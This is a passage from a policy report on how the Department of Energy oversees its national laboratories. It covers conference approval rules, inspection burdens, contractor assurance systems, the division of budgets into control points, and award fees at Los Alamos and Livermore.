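A laboratory may also need approval from its site office and several headquarters offices before it can work for an outside customer, sign a research agreement with a company, host a foreign visitor or send staff abroad. This usually works tolerably. Approval of a project for an outside customer could take two to four weeks, but some laboratories reported waits of several months to a year, which had driven customers and collaborators away. The commissioners thought that disputes over intellectual property and requests to change standard terms might explain some of these delays, and such disputes would take time under any system.

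Conferences are a better test because the rules changed abruptly. Before 2012 the laboratories decided for themselves who attended. At NNSA's laboratories, an analyst checked the budget, a line manager judged the case for attending and an associate director approved it, usually within weeks, according to GAO's *Defense Science and Technology* (2015).

Inspectors general then reported excessive spending on conferences at other federal agencies, including the General Services Administration. In May 2012 the White House budget office required all agencies to get a senior official's approval for any conference costing an agency more than $100,000, and only the head of the agency could allow one costing more than $500,000. The Department of Energy extended these rules to its contractors by memorandum and never issued an order on the subject, so the rules bypassed the process for reviewing directives.

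The thresholds applied to the whole department's combined spending on a conference, so one physicist's trip to a large meeting could count towards the $100,000 threshold. Berkeley Lab told its staff that each laboratory therefore had to set up a way to track its conference spending. Fermilab's *Conference Approvals* required staff to give at least 70 days' notice of every conference they planned to attend.

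Staff at every laboratory the commissioners visited told them that the new rules discouraged scientists from going to conferences. Six laboratories supplied figures on employee attendance.

| Laboratory | 2009 | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne | 1,969 | 3,541 | +80% |
| Fermilab | 387 | 917 | +137% |
| Thomas Jefferson | 506 | 706 | +40% |
| Princeton Plasma Physics | 290 | 264 | −9% |
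| Savannah River | 900 | 567 | −37% |
| NETL (run by federal employees) | 669 | 453 | −32% |

Total conference attendance rose by 37 percent, with about nine-tenths of the increase at Argonne. This rules out the simplest complaint, that the new system kept laboratory scientists from attending conferences, but it doesn't show that the rules were harmless.

The figures skip 2012 and 2013, when the rules were newest, and the department had begun to relax the rules before 2014. Berkeley Lab's *DOE Conference Reporting Update* (2013) told staff in October that the department would start approving recurring conferences in advance. Research budgets also changed between 2009 and 2014. The rules themselves made laboratories record attendance more carefully, so part of the increase may come from better counting. Nobody counted the scientists who never applied because of the paperwork.

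The figures also leave out the weapons laboratories, where GAO heard that conference attendance had fallen. A Sandia official estimated that the laboratory sent 23 people to a large materials science conference in 2013, down from 45 in 2011. Los Alamos had usually sent about 100 researchers to a computing conference and got approval for 40 in 2014. But GAO could not say how much of the decline was due to the approval rules. The same White House memorandum had told agencies to spend 30 percent less on travel than in 2010, and automatic budget cuts followed in 2013.

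The evidence of delay and expense is stronger. At Livermore, a conference approval took up to nine months, and the final review at headquarters averaged 49 days. For ten important conferences in 2013, Sandia counted 51 approvals that arrived less than 20 days before the event. Organisers often invite speakers and ask for papers three to six months ahead, so a scientist waiting for approval had to decline or risk cancelling at short notice. Los Alamos reported that its yearly staff costs for overseeing conferences rose from $0.2 million to $1.6 million, and that it spent another $708,500 on software to meet the reporting rules.

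The department largely gave way in August 2015. In *Updated Guidance on Conference-Related Activities and Spending*, Deputy Secretary Sherwood-Randall (2015) told laboratories they could manage attendance at outside conferences themselves, but she kept federal approval for expensive conferences that the department or its contractors sponsored. Even then, staff had to keep using the old system until their contracting officer had added a new clause to the laboratory's contract. The clause originally required the laboratory's director or chief operating officer to approve costs above $100,000 for a single outside conference. The version now in Fermilab's *Prime Contract* omits this and requires only that the laboratory have a process for tracking and justifying the costs.

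Nobody is likely to find out how much harm the stricter rules did. GAO recommended that the department analyse how changes in attendance might put NNSA's scientific mission at risk. The department first agreed, then decided that faster approvals had made the analysis unnecessary, and in 2019 said it would take no further action.

### Recommendations 7 and 8

Recommendation 8 of the 2015 commission (Glauthier and colleagues) asked the department to consult specialists more fully about the benefits and effects of a proposed requirement, and to match the degree of control to the risk. The commissioners wanted the office drafting a rule to present an analysis of its value and impact before final approval. They also wanted people from the site offices and laboratories to help write the rule, and most rules to expire after a set number of years unless no outside standard could replace them. The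 analysis would deal directly with the late discovery of costs, provided that someone outside that office checked it. The commissioners suggested a new risk office that might do so. They did not propose giving the laboratories a vote on the review board.

Recommendation 7 was that the department should give laboratories more discretion "whenever possible" and keep approvals to a minimum. For instance, it could let site offices or laboratory directors decide about conferences and foreign visitors, and review their decisions once or twice a year. For some work, laboratories should also be able to follow federal, state and national standards instead of the department's requirements, as the Kansas City weapons-components plant had already tried with low-risk manufacturing. The department has since moved a little in the same direction. Wright (2025), in *Strengthening National Laboratory Efficiency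 and Mission Execution*, ordered officials to remove requirements on employees' pay and benefits from laboratory contracts unless a law or regulation mandated them or the department needed them to monitor its pension liabilities.

The commissioners recommended allowing outside standards only for "non-nuclear, non-high-hazard, unclassified activities", because they thought suitable outside standards may not exist for nuclear, dangerous or secret work. The test applies to each activity, not each laboratory, so Los Alamos could use ordinary commercial standards for its payroll while the department's own rules continued to govern weapons design. A laboratory that did mostly classified research would get little from this part of the recommendation, even if none of that research was nuclear or highly hazardous. It could still benefit from the commissioners' recommendation to reduce approvals, which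 was not limited to unclassified work.

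## How much federal inspection do the laboratories face, and why does it vary?

A laboratory also has to show that it follows the rules in its contract. The site office does most of the checking. The department's Inspector General looks for waste and fraud, and its Office of Enterprise Assessments inspects safety and security. GAO and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board also conduct reviews. Glauthier and colleagues collected lists of these inspections from all 17 laboratories for fiscal year 2014 and asked five research organisations outside the department for comparable figures.

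### Overseers on site

Each of the three weapons laboratories had more than 80 federal overseers in its field office. Oak Ridge had 40, the most of any Office of Science laboratory. NASA had 31 at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and the Air Force had at most two at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does defense research.

| Laboratory | Sponsor | Federal overseers on site | External assessments, fiscal 2014 |
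|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | NNSA | 83 | 324 |
| Sandia | NNSA | 81 | 120 |
| Los Alamos | NNSA | 86 | 116 |
| Brookhaven | Office of Science | 27 | about 70 |
| Princeton Plasma Physics | Office of Science | 9 | 27 |
| Ames | Office of Science | 3 | 12 |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | Air Force | 0 to 2 | 72 |
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory | NASA | 31 | 23 |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Navy | 10.5 | 15 |
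| Aerospace Corporation | Air Force | 0 | 3 |

Budget size accounts for much of the difference in the number of overseers. Sandia, with a budget of $2.5 billion, and Brookhaven, with $770 million, each had a little over three overseers for every $100 million. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory had about two. Sandia's field office was therefore ordinary for the department on this measure. The Air Force differed more, keeping nobody on site at the $890 million Aerospace Corporation.

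These figures leave out federal staff who work elsewhere. The department's support centers employed about 1,700 people, 921 of them at NNSA's complex in Albuquerque. Their administrative work did not harm the laboratories, but problems arose where a support center could also withhold approval. The Office of Science had recently removed that power from its own centers, while NNSA had left it in place when it reorganised Albuquerque in 2011.

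Reporting lines within a site office matter too. At Oak Ridge, the contracting officer did not work for the site office manager until 2009. The commissioners found that some contracting officers at other sites had needlessly delayed transferring money to projects. Recommendation 10 would put everyone in a site office under its manager and make supporting the laboratory's mission the office's main job. Recommendation 11 would move all approvals from the support centers to the site offices or headquarters.

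Some site offices had halved their staff. At SLAC and Lawrence Berkeley, the managers didn't replace people who left, and both offices still did everything the law required. When NNSA studied how many people its field offices needed, it ignored the possibility that better checks by the contractors would reduce the work.

### Inspections

In these counts, an external assessment is an audit or inspection of a laboratory's operations, but not its science, by anyone outside the laboratory and its parent organisation. Livermore reported 324, far more than any other laboratory, and about 200 of them came from its own field office. Without those, Livermore's total would be close to those of Sandia and Los Alamos, even though theirs include field office inspections. NNSA oversees all three laboratories and all three do hazardous work, so neither the agency nor the hazards can explain the gap. Either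 Livermore's field office inspected far more often or the people who compiled the lists counted differently.

It may be some of both. Glauthier and colleagues warned that sites defined audits, inspections and assessments differently, and that the counts alone could not support any conclusion. Pacific Northwest listed about 7,400 assessments of itself in a year. Around 6,000 were checks of individual spaces, and Glauthier and colleagues removed these and some project reviews to reach a comparable figure of 692. They also left out more than 1,000 walkthroughs by Livermore's field office. They counted any assessment open at any point in the year, so a GAO audit, which typically lasted about 12 months, could appear in the totals for two years.

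The comparison with outside laboratories is even less reliable, because the commissioners asked those organisations only for a total. The commissioners concluded that laboratories outside the department seem to have fewer assessments, particularly for their budgets. This is true of the Aerospace Corporation and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but Lincoln had more assessments per dollar than Sandia or Idaho, with almost no federal staff on site. Staff of the National Academy of Public Administration, whose earlier comparison the commissioners cited, thought that inspections at other agencies' centers were less intrusive. The main difference they saw was that the department's site offices added their own inspections to everyone else's.

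The commissioners also compared the number of internal and external assessments at each laboratory, reasoning that a high ratio of internal to external showed that overseers trusted the laboratory. Brookhaven had 185 internal assessments and 71 external, Livermore had 172 and 324, and Sandia had 606 and 120. Sandia's ratio was nearly twice Brookhaven's, but its staff still complained of constant inspection. Sandia did about half of its internal assessments to satisfy a requirement, so a high ratio may itself be a result of federal control.

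### Who found inspections burdensome

When the commissioners pressed them, only the three weapons laboratories and Oak Ridge called assessments generally burdensome. The other laboratories could describe bad inspections but did not consider them a serious problem. Brookhaven's site office inspected it unusually often for a laboratory of its size, but Brookhaven's staff got on well with the office and did not mind. The commissioners concluded that assessments were "not a crippling issue" at most laboratories, whereas earlier panels had found the burden widespread.

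Oak Ridge complained about the Inspector General, who had 39 staff nearby, more than at any other field location. The laboratory cited an audit of software licenses that found $600,000 of unnecessary spending over three years, and said the audit had cost more than it could save. The weapons laboratories had more to complain about. In a single year, GAO, the Inspector General and an NNSA finance office all examined Sandia's work for outside customers, and none reported a serious deficiency.

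Documents that don't count as inspections can also put pressure on laboratories. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's representatives publish one-page weekly updates on the sites they watch. Laboratories sometimes treat a suggestion in an update as a formal recommendation from the board, and become more cautious than the board asked.

This evidence rests on impressions, because very few laboratories recorded the hours they spent on inspections. NETL recorded about 1,200 hours for four audits by the Inspector General. An Office of Science working group tried to measure the burden at its ten laboratories but failed for lack of records. Livermore had only just begun to track the time it spent on external assessments, but it estimated that its internal assessments took 345,000 hours a year, the full-time work of more than 150 people, and cost $32 million a year. That was the largest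 cost figure anyone produced, and Livermore estimated that 40 percent of those internal assessments were compulsory.

The commissioners wanted every laboratory to consider tracking its hours. They also backed the working group's proposal that the department's inspecting offices publish a yearly analysis of costs and benefits.

### Three months at Idaho

The best-documented case of a burdensome inspection took place at Idaho in 2014, when the department was reviewing security at many of its sites after a breach at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. Glauthier and colleagues give the laboratory's account. The inspectors asked for 15,000 pages of printed documents in advance, then asked for them again when they arrived. They had told the laboratory to expect the inspection to last three weeks, but it ran from 16 January to 17 April.

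In that time the inspectors ran two full-scale mock attacks, 350 tests of staff performance and 273 tests of physical security equipment, and held 150 briefings, meetings and interviews. At the end they gave the laboratory two hours to review 200 pages of findings. Idaho estimated its own costs at $1.3 million and the inspectors' time at more than 6,000 hours. Its security staff had already identified every problem the inspectors found.

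The $1.3 million was about a tenth of one percent of the laboratory's yearly budget, and the inspection may still have been useful. Nobody can know that a laboratory's list of its own problems is complete until someone else has checked. A laboratory may also fail to fix a problem it knows about. The DOE Inspector General found that the known problems at Y-12 had included maintenance and system faults that eventually contributed to the breach there. Asking for the same documents twice, or taking four times as long as promised, is much harder to defend.

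The inspecting office, now the Office of Enterprise Assessments, told the commissioners that it could not leave critical security inspections to site offices because their staff lacked the training. Some laboratories preferred its methods because its large teams gathered the information they needed on site, whereas other inspectors went home and then sent long requests for data.

### Requests for data

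Livermore logged more than 155 data requests in one year, not counting informal calls. Many came without an explanation of what the data were for, so staff had to go back to the requester. At the Office of Science, having a single contact screen such requests had reduced the problem but not ended it.

The National Academy of Public Administration had wanted each site office to act as gatekeeper for requests to its laboratory. The commissioners saw a flaw in this, because many requests went to every laboratory, and one well-informed person at headquarters could often answer them all. In recommendation 13, they proposed a single point of control, either in the department or in each stewarding office.

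NNSA later tried to identify and limit unauthorised requests. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) reported that few contractor staff had noticed any relief. In July 2025, GAO was still urging NNSA to reduce duplicate requests by collecting financial data from its contractors in a common format.

### How a contractor assurance system works

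The department's main way of limiting duplicate inspection is to have each laboratory inspect itself and have federal officials check that it does so properly. It introduced contractor assurance systems in 2005 and wrote them into the laboratories' contracts. According to GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026), the governing order requires a contractor to assess its own work, paying particular attention to activities that could have serious consequences. The contractor must record the problems it finds, rank them by significance, correct them and share the lessons. It must also compare its performance with other organisations', keep the contracting officer informed and test whether the whole system works.

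Federal officials then judge the system and inspect less in areas where it has proved reliable. They may observe one of the laboratory's assessments, or conduct it jointly with the laboratory, instead of doing a separate one. At nuclear facilities, they must perform some checks of safety controls no matter how good the contractor's system is.

Pacific Northwest's site office used a formula to decide which hazards to inspect first. The laboratory scored each hazard from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, then multiplied the two. It gave "injury working alone" a likelihood of 2, down from 4 without its precautions, and an impact of 3, for a score of 6. Federal officials then scored the same hazard from 1 to 5 on recent performance, confidence from past oversight, recent changes, the importance of the controls, and external factors. Their scores were 1, 5, 2, 1 and 1, an average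 of 2. Multiplying the laboratory's score by this average gave a final score of 12. Final scores for the 44 worker-safety topics ranged from 0 to 41, so officials would look first at higher-scoring topics such as electrical safety or fire protection.

The method is easy to follow, but if the laboratory underrates a hazard, the final score will also be too low. Averaging can also hide a warning. Officials gave this hazard the worst possible score for confidence from past oversight, presumably because nobody had reviewed it recently, but the four lower scores brought the average down.

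Glauthier and colleagues presented Argonne as the main success. Its radiation protection program had repeatedly broken federal rules since before 2005, and traditional inspection had not fixed the problem. Under the new system, the University of Chicago, the parent organisation, took a closer interest, and the laboratory showed the site office what its managers were doing about each failure. The site office then explained to the department's enforcement staff that the laboratory was improving. Some people at headquarters took the violations as proof that contractor assurance did not work, while people at the site thought it had made the problems easier to see. The laboratory eventually complied with the rules. Its site office now does fewer independent reviews and more joint ones than in 2010.

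This account comes from the people who ran the system, and the University of Chicago's closer involvement may deserve much of the credit. But years of the older style of inspection had already failed at Argonne.

### An added layer at NNSA

NNSA directed its contractors to set up assurance systems in 2011. Its field offices checked whether each system was rigorous enough but mostly kept inspecting as before, so the weapons laboratories had to run the new systems and host the old inspections. The commissioners thought NNSA had treated assurance as a set of measurements for the laboratories to maintain, which didn't require federal staff to change what they did. They ranked NNSA last among the stewarding offices on this too.

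GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2015) helps explain why inspection varies. NNSA had told its field offices to weigh the risk of an activity, the contractor's past performance and the maturity of its assurance system, but had given them little guidance on how. Five of the seven offices had complete procedures for judging maturity, though with different rating scales, and the other two had none. NNSA had also dropped its process for checking the offices' methods, and did not know whether it had enough qualified people for oversight.

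GAO's concern was partly the opposite of the commissioners'. Field office staff had told its auditors that they might rely too heavily on the contractors' information if they were short-staffed. Both problems can easily occur together because, without an agreed standard for trusting a contractor's data, one official will inspect everything and another will accept untested data.

GAO has since closed all five of its recommendations. NNSA revised its policy in 2016, 2019 and December 2024. The latest version describes how to assess risk, past performance and the maturity of a contractor's system. NNSA also began peer reviews of site governance in 2017, starting in Nevada and at Livermore. By 2020 the National Academies found relations between NNSA and its contractors clearly better, especially among senior managers. The Academies' panel thought that combining each site's inspections into one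 yearly plan had perhaps helped more than limiting data requests. But many of the contractors' staff still expected to take the blame for anything that went wrong, and some of the paperwork that annoyed scientists came from the contractors' own managers.

### Can officials rely on the contractor's checks?

The 2015 commission recommended making "maximum use" of assessments by laboratories and site offices, with appropriate verification, to avoid duplicating them (Recommendation 12). It also recommended making assurance systems more uniform and using peer reviews to improve them, as the Office of Science had done at its ten laboratories since 2010 (Recommendation 9).

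More recent evidence shows how much depends on the verification. It comes mostly from contractors who clean up contaminated sites, including land at Idaho and Los Alamos, rather than from the companies that run the laboratories, but the same order on assurance systems applied to both. In August 2026 GAO reported that federal officials at the Hanford site in Washington state and at Idaho had declared their cleanup contractors' systems effective without defining "effective". At Hanford, the contractor's own review of 33 serious problems found that it had improperly closed and poorly documented 13 of them. At Los Alamos, an internal review found that managers had pressed staff to classify problems as minor.

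At Idaho, the cleanup contractor recorded 15 incidents in eight months that put workers at risk of too much radiation. One official there said you could call the system effective because it had exposed the trend, or ineffective because similar incidents had happened 15 times before anyone spotted it.

GAO quoted figures from a 2024 review in which the Office of Enterprise Assessments examined a representative sample of about 4,000 problems at nine sites and found that contractors had mishandled a quarter of them. Four contractors had labelled hundreds of failures to meet nuclear safety requirements as suggestions, lessons or optional improvements. A contractor has an interest in making its problems look small, even when the site office and the laboratory trust each other.

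The rules have also been changing. Fermilab's contract dropped the department's order on assurance systems in August 2025, although the Office of Science requires such a system through a separate clause. A new order on independent inspections was added to the contract a year later. The Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Program* (2026) describes the inspectors as independent because they neither manage the work nor make policy.

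Officials who rely on a contractor's checks need enough staff to test those checks. The headquarters of the department's cleanup office has not done its planned assessments of its field offices since 2020. The office's staff fell from 1,272 to 856 between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, leaving vacant 45 percent of the posts it had said it needed, according to the American Nuclear Society's *GAO: Staffing problems continue to plague DOE-EM*.

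## How does dividing the budget take decisions away from the laboratory?

Congress, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), department headquarters and individual project managers all divide a laboratory's money before a scientist can spend it. A control point is a portion that the laboratory must track separately and cannot freely combine with another. A director can hire someone for a promising new line of work if the budget arrives in a few large portions, but may have to ask several federal officials first if the same sum arrives in hundreds of small ones.

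### From one appropriation to 2,369 control points

Congress first makes an appropriation, which is a sum for a broad purpose. For fiscal year 2026, it provided about $20.4 billion for nuclear weapons work in a single appropriation (Congressional Record, 2026). A table in the explanatory statement accompanying the act then divides each appropriation into programs, projects and activities. These statements are not normally law, but Congress can make them binding by referring to them in the act, as GAO explained in a June 2026 legal decision.

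OMB then releases the money, a step called apportionment. It can do so by period, project, or both, or for future years, and it can add footnotes with legal effect, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Protect Democracy's *Flagging anomalous apportionments* describes footnotes that require an agency to get OMB's approval for a spending plan before it can use the money. An agency that exceeds its apportionment breaks the law, so OMB's divisions bind the department too. In 2015 OMB released the Office of Science's money quarter by quarter but did not do this with weapons money.

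The department itself chose most of the remaining divisions. Program offices at headquarters assign the money to nine-digit reporting codes, which separate projects at different sites. Project managers then split each code into tasks with their own milestones. Glauthier and colleagues published the department's count of control points in its fiscal year 2014 accounts.

| Program | Appropriations | Lines set by Congress | Reporting codes | Codes divided by place | Including earlier years' money |
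|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1 | 70 | 321 | 1,278 | 2,369 |
| Office of Science | 3 | 26 | 253 | 1,054 | 2,120 |
| Defense cleanup | 2 | 33 | 119 | 609 | 1,292 |
| Energy efficiency and renewable energy | 3 | 18 | 84 | 553 | 1,253 |

In the weapons program, headquarters divided Congress's 70 budget lines into 321 budget codes. Each code covered work at about four sites on average, which made 1,278 control points, one for each code at each site. Money left over from earlier years stayed in separate accounts, which nearly doubled the number of control points.

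These figures cover a whole program, so they make the burden on any one laboratory look larger than it was. The weapons program had eight sites, so an average site would have had about 300 control points. Any organisation with eight sites also needs to know how much it spends at each. The Office of Science had almost as many control points as the weapons program, yet its laboratories had the best relations with their overseers. The number of control points probably matters less than how easily a laboratory can move money between them.

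The figures show that headquarters did most of the dividing, and that some of it had no basis in law. In 2009 the National Academy of Public Administration found 392 control points in the finance office's yearly table, of which only 324 reflected limits set by Congress. Program heads and others had added 117 more. The finance office also set separate limits on leftover money, although OMB did not require them. The Academy recommended that the office stop, but it declined.

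The field office that oversees the National Renewable Energy Laboratory later reduced the number of control points without new legislation. By January 2013 it had cut them from 237 to 8 for solar research and from 176 to 9 for wind. But in 2015 laboratory staff told the commissioners that the energy efficiency office, which pays for this research, had the tightest controls of all. They blamed the project managers' rigid task lists. Merging accounts had not removed these lists because they sit outside the department's accounting system.

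### Moving money across a line

If one weapons project ran short while another had money to spare, and Congress had funded them on separate lines, the department could move at most $5 million or 10 percent of a line, whichever was lower, without going to Congress. The limit was therefore $3 million on a $30 million line and $5 million, or 2.5 percent, on a $200 million line, so it was proportionally tightest for the largest programs. Under the Department of Energy's *Budget Execution Topics and Accounting for Appropriations* (2023), all changes to a line in the same year's money count together towards the limit.

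Above the limit, a program office must make the request for the laboratory. The department's finance office reviews the request, OMB approves it, and the appropriations committees then get 30 days' notice. NNSA told the 2015 commission that congressional approval took three to six months. The department usually sent its requests in batches, which reduced the paperwork but presumably made some projects wait longer.

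Before 2026, the law required the department only to notify the committees of a transfer. If they objected, the department's own rules stopped the transfer unless its chief financial officer explicitly approved it, so the committees' power to block a transfer rested largely on custom. The act for fiscal year 2026 made their prior approval a legal requirement. The Secretary of Energy can waive this requirement if compliance would pose a substantial risk to national security, health or the environment, but must tell the committees within three days of the waiver.

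In principle, a laboratory needs no approval to move money between two reporting codes on the same congressional line. But it still has to send the request to headquarters, where officials check it against Congress's limits and make the change in the accounts. In a 2011 analysis, the department found that its system took 44 to 77 days to distribute funds after a program asked for a change, a delay it called unacceptable.

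Small portions also affect what scientists work on. Oak Ridge had $2.5 billion in multiyear funding spread over more than 2,500 projects, 40 percent of them worth less than $50,000. Its managers estimated that a lead scientist needed at least ten projects to stay fully employed and spent a fifth of their time writing proposals. Some of that writing is due to competition for research money, but scientists also have to win more projects when each one is smaller.

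A director at Fermilab told the commissioners that he lacked the flexibility to recruit a scientist he considered essential. The National Research Council committee that studied science at the weapons laboratories made a similar complaint. Those laboratories had once been able to pay for a strong research program out of their weapons budgets, but the committee thought the growing number of budget categories and restrictions had in effect ended this and made it harder to recruit talented people.

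### The B61 bomb and the International Space Station

The program to extend the life of the B61 nuclear bomb is the clearest example of budget division below the level of Congress. Congress set one budget control on the program, and NNSA added four reporting codes. The project office then split these into just under 650 funding increments. Sandia officials told staff of the National Academy of Public Administration that several federal managers were responsible for each portion of the program's money, and that this could jeopardise an already tight schedule.

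The commissioners compared the B61 with NASA's work on the International Space Station, another large and complex program. The station's program office drew up a spending plan, and NASA headquarters accepted it as long as it stayed within Congress's limits, then passed on the money. Officials at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which a contractor runs for NASA, said they had received about $250 million a year for the station as a single item. They decided how much to spend on hardware, software and mission planning.

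Congress restricted both agencies similarly. NASA must also notify Congress, and in practice get its approval, before moving money between its main budget categories. Glauthier and colleagues attributed the difference to trust, but also described practical arrangements that would help even where trust is limited. Headquarters and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory planned the work together. Headquarters often held back part of each allocation for emergencies, so it did not have to take money from one project to help another. NASA charged a project's labor, travel and purchases to the same code, and project managers regularly reported spending and technical progress to headquarters.

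The comparison probably makes NASA look better than it should. The station's program office was at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, which NASA runs with its own employees, so much of this freedom went to federal staff rather than to a contractor. A program run from Houston is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received its money as a single item.

The B61's single congressional control is also misleading, because the program depended on facilities and staff at several sites that Congress funded through other lines. The B61 was better off than other weapons programs in some respects. The National Academies' *Other Governance and Management Issues Examined in the Past Year* (2020) reports that the Augustine-Mies panel had noted with approval that the program's manager controlled a significant share of the necessary resources and had a 5 percent reserve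 from Congress. But a federal manager held that flexibility, and the laboratories still received their money in small amounts.

In Recommendation 14, the 2015 commission asked the department to reduce this kind of division by merging reporting codes at the highest possible level, funding work for longer periods and setting fewer milestones. It also recommended that, where the law allowed, laboratories be able to move money between codes for closely related research by notifying headquarters instead of asking permission. The energy efficiency office had already told its managers in 2014 to halve the number of portions, double their size and set one milestone per quarter. It still checked results every 12 to 18 months to decide whether each project should continue.

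### Section 301(d) and temporary budgets

When Congress has not passed a budget by the start of the fiscal year on 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which lets agencies keep spending at roughly the previous year's rate. The department could once manage this temporary money in broad categories. A clause in the spending act for 2012 instead made the detailed table of programs, projects and activities binding, and Congress reinstated the clause as section 301(d) for 2014 and 2015. Department staff gave one example in which the number of categories rose from 30 to over 300.

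OMB's *Section 123—Apportionments Under Continuing Resolutions* (2025) gives the example of a continuing resolution that covers the first 76 days of the fiscal year and releases 20.82 percent of the annual rate. At that rate, a $20 million account gets about $4.2 million. If the account is a single pool, a laboratory could spend $1 million of it on equipment in October. If it is divided into ten equal lines and each gets only its own share, each line has about $416,000, and the purchase has to wait even if money on the other nine lines is unspent.

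The commissioners said this had a "hugely negative impact" on how headquarters got money to the laboratories. In recommendation 15 they asked Congress to repeal section 301(d) as soon as feasible.

Congress never did, but OMB largely solved the problem by changing its own instructions. The National Academies' panel on reform at NNSA met officials from OMB, the department and the contractors during 2018 and 2019, and concluded that the revision "effectively eliminates" the burden. Under OMB's 2025 instructions, an account under a short continuing resolution gets its share as a whole, so the agency need not cut each line in proportion, though it must still respect the lines over the full year. The department therefore regained some control over when to spend the money, without reducing Congress's control over what it was for. OMB could presumably reverse the change as easily as it made it.

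### What Congress's lines protect

The best argument for narrow budget lines is that they let Congress decide what public money pays for. If Congress gave the department the money in fewer, broader lines, headquarters would gain the discretion and might pass none of it on to the laboratories.

The department tested this arrangement in 2025 by moving more than $1 billion between clean energy programs in its spending plan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration*. Congress had funded the whole year through a continuing resolution that kept the 2024 table in force for most accounts but exempted the weapons program. Solar, wind, vehicle and building research lost money, while geothermal energy was one of the programs that gained. The department reported an enacted amount of $488 million for geothermal technologies, although the table allowed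 $118 million.

GAO concluded that the table was legally binding. The department appeared to have spent more than the table allowed in five accounts, though GAO could not rule out that it had used leftover money from earlier years. In the 2026 act, Congress added that the department must spend the money "in the amounts" the table specifies. It also required three business days' notice before the department gives a laboratory $25 million or more directly for anything other than operations.

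An observer quoted in E&E News' *What the spending ‘minibus’ means for DOE, Energy Star* expected another such diversion to affect long-term research and staffing at the national laboratories. A laboratory that studies wind power may therefore welcome a budget line from which the Secretary cannot divert money, even though it also prevents the laboratory's director from spending the money on something else.

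Congress also has reason to trace the money. The Augustine-Mies panel thought that NNSA had badly damaged its credibility by failing to estimate costs and carry out projects as planned, and the National Academy of Public Administration accepted that Congress and federal managers need to see where funds go. But this need supports regular spending reports better than advance permission, since Congress can trace money that a laboratory has moved as long as the laboratory records the move. Shortly before the 2015 commission reported, Senate appropriations staff tried to reduce the number of budget lines in the weapons program but did not succeed.

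Some laboratories didn't see the division of their budgets as a problem. Most of the senior laboratory officials the Academy's staff asked thought the department's planning left them free to work on the most critical research. Laboratories had more trouble when they had many sponsors, each with its own rules. One Office of Science laboratory ran six separate reporting systems to satisfy different headquarters offices. The commissioners found no evidence that moving money between Congress's budget lines caused difficulty outside the weapons program. In that program, one weapon might depend on work at eight sites, and a delay in moving money could hold up production.

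## Do award fees improve management or invite closer control?

A contractor earns a fee on top of its costs. Part of the fee may be fixed in advance, and the rest, called the award fee, depends on how federal officials score the contractor's work each year. Officials hope contractors will manage better if they can lose money by managing badly. The 2015 commission thought the award fee had mostly encouraged federal staff to supervise in detail, and recommended abolishing it at the national laboratories.

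### How NNSA scored Los Alamos in 2025

The cycle starts shortly before the fiscal year begins on 1 October, when NNSA issues a plan that sets the criteria for judging a laboratory's contractor. NNSA's *FY 2025 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2024) for Los Alamos is dated 12 September. During the year, headquarters offices and the field office gather information, some of it from the contractor's own assurance system. After the year ends, NNSA gives each goal a rating and a percentage, and pays the contractor that percentage of the fee available for that goal. A good record can also help the contractor keep the contract longer.

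In NNSA's *Triad National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), the agency scored Triad, the company that runs Los Alamos, on six goals.

| Goal | Fee at risk ($ million) | Score | Fee earned ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 10.0 | 90% | 9.0 |
| Global nuclear security | 2.8 | 93% | 2.6 |
| Science and technology | 2.8 | 98% | 2.8 |
| Safety, security and business operations | 4.3 | 85% | 3.6 |
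| Construction and infrastructure | 4.3 | 75% | 3.2 |
| Leadership | 4.3 | 93% | 4.0 |
| Total | 28.5 | 89% | 25.2 |

Many of Triad's high-priority construction projects ran late or over budget, and NNSA complained of a "lack of urgency", but the low score cost the company only about $1.1 million. Triad also receives a fixed fee. For the previous year, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination* (Robbins, 2024) listed $25.1 million in fixed fee and $25.4 million in award fee, so Triad collected about 95 percent of the most it could have earned.

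The 2025 goals contained 34 objectives. NNSA's comments on them ranged from the production of plutonium cores for warheads to subcontractor travel allowances that exceeded the limit. An evaluation this detailed requires a lot of checking, whether by the contractor or the government.

Seven of NNSA's eight contractors scored between 89 and 92 percent, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*, which gave no overall percentage for the eighth. The seven may have performed about equally well, but a three-point difference at Los Alamos is worth less than $1 million, which gives a company little reason to try to outdo its peers.

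### What changed when companies joined the University of California

The University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore alone from their founding, for less than $10 million a year each, according to the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013). It also had more freedom than most contractors. In the 1990s GAO complained that the university could direct its own research at the laboratories without first getting the department's approval, while its total compensation rose from $13 million to about $30 million a year.

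After several security incidents at Los Alamos, the department opened the laboratory's contract to competition in 2005. According to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), a new company formed by the university, the engineering firm Bechtel and two other firms took over in June 2006. A second company, formed by the same four partners and the research organisation Battelle, took over Livermore in October 2007.

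NNSA told the Research Council's committee that it had raised the fees significantly to attract industrial bidders. At Livermore, the university could earn $4.3 million in fiscal 2007, according to the Department of Energy's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*. A year later the new company could earn $45.5 million, of which $31.9 million was at risk, seven times the university's fee. At Los Alamos the maximum for fiscal 2008 was $73.3 million. Under NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Plan* (2007), 30 percent of that was fixed and 70 percent depended on performance.

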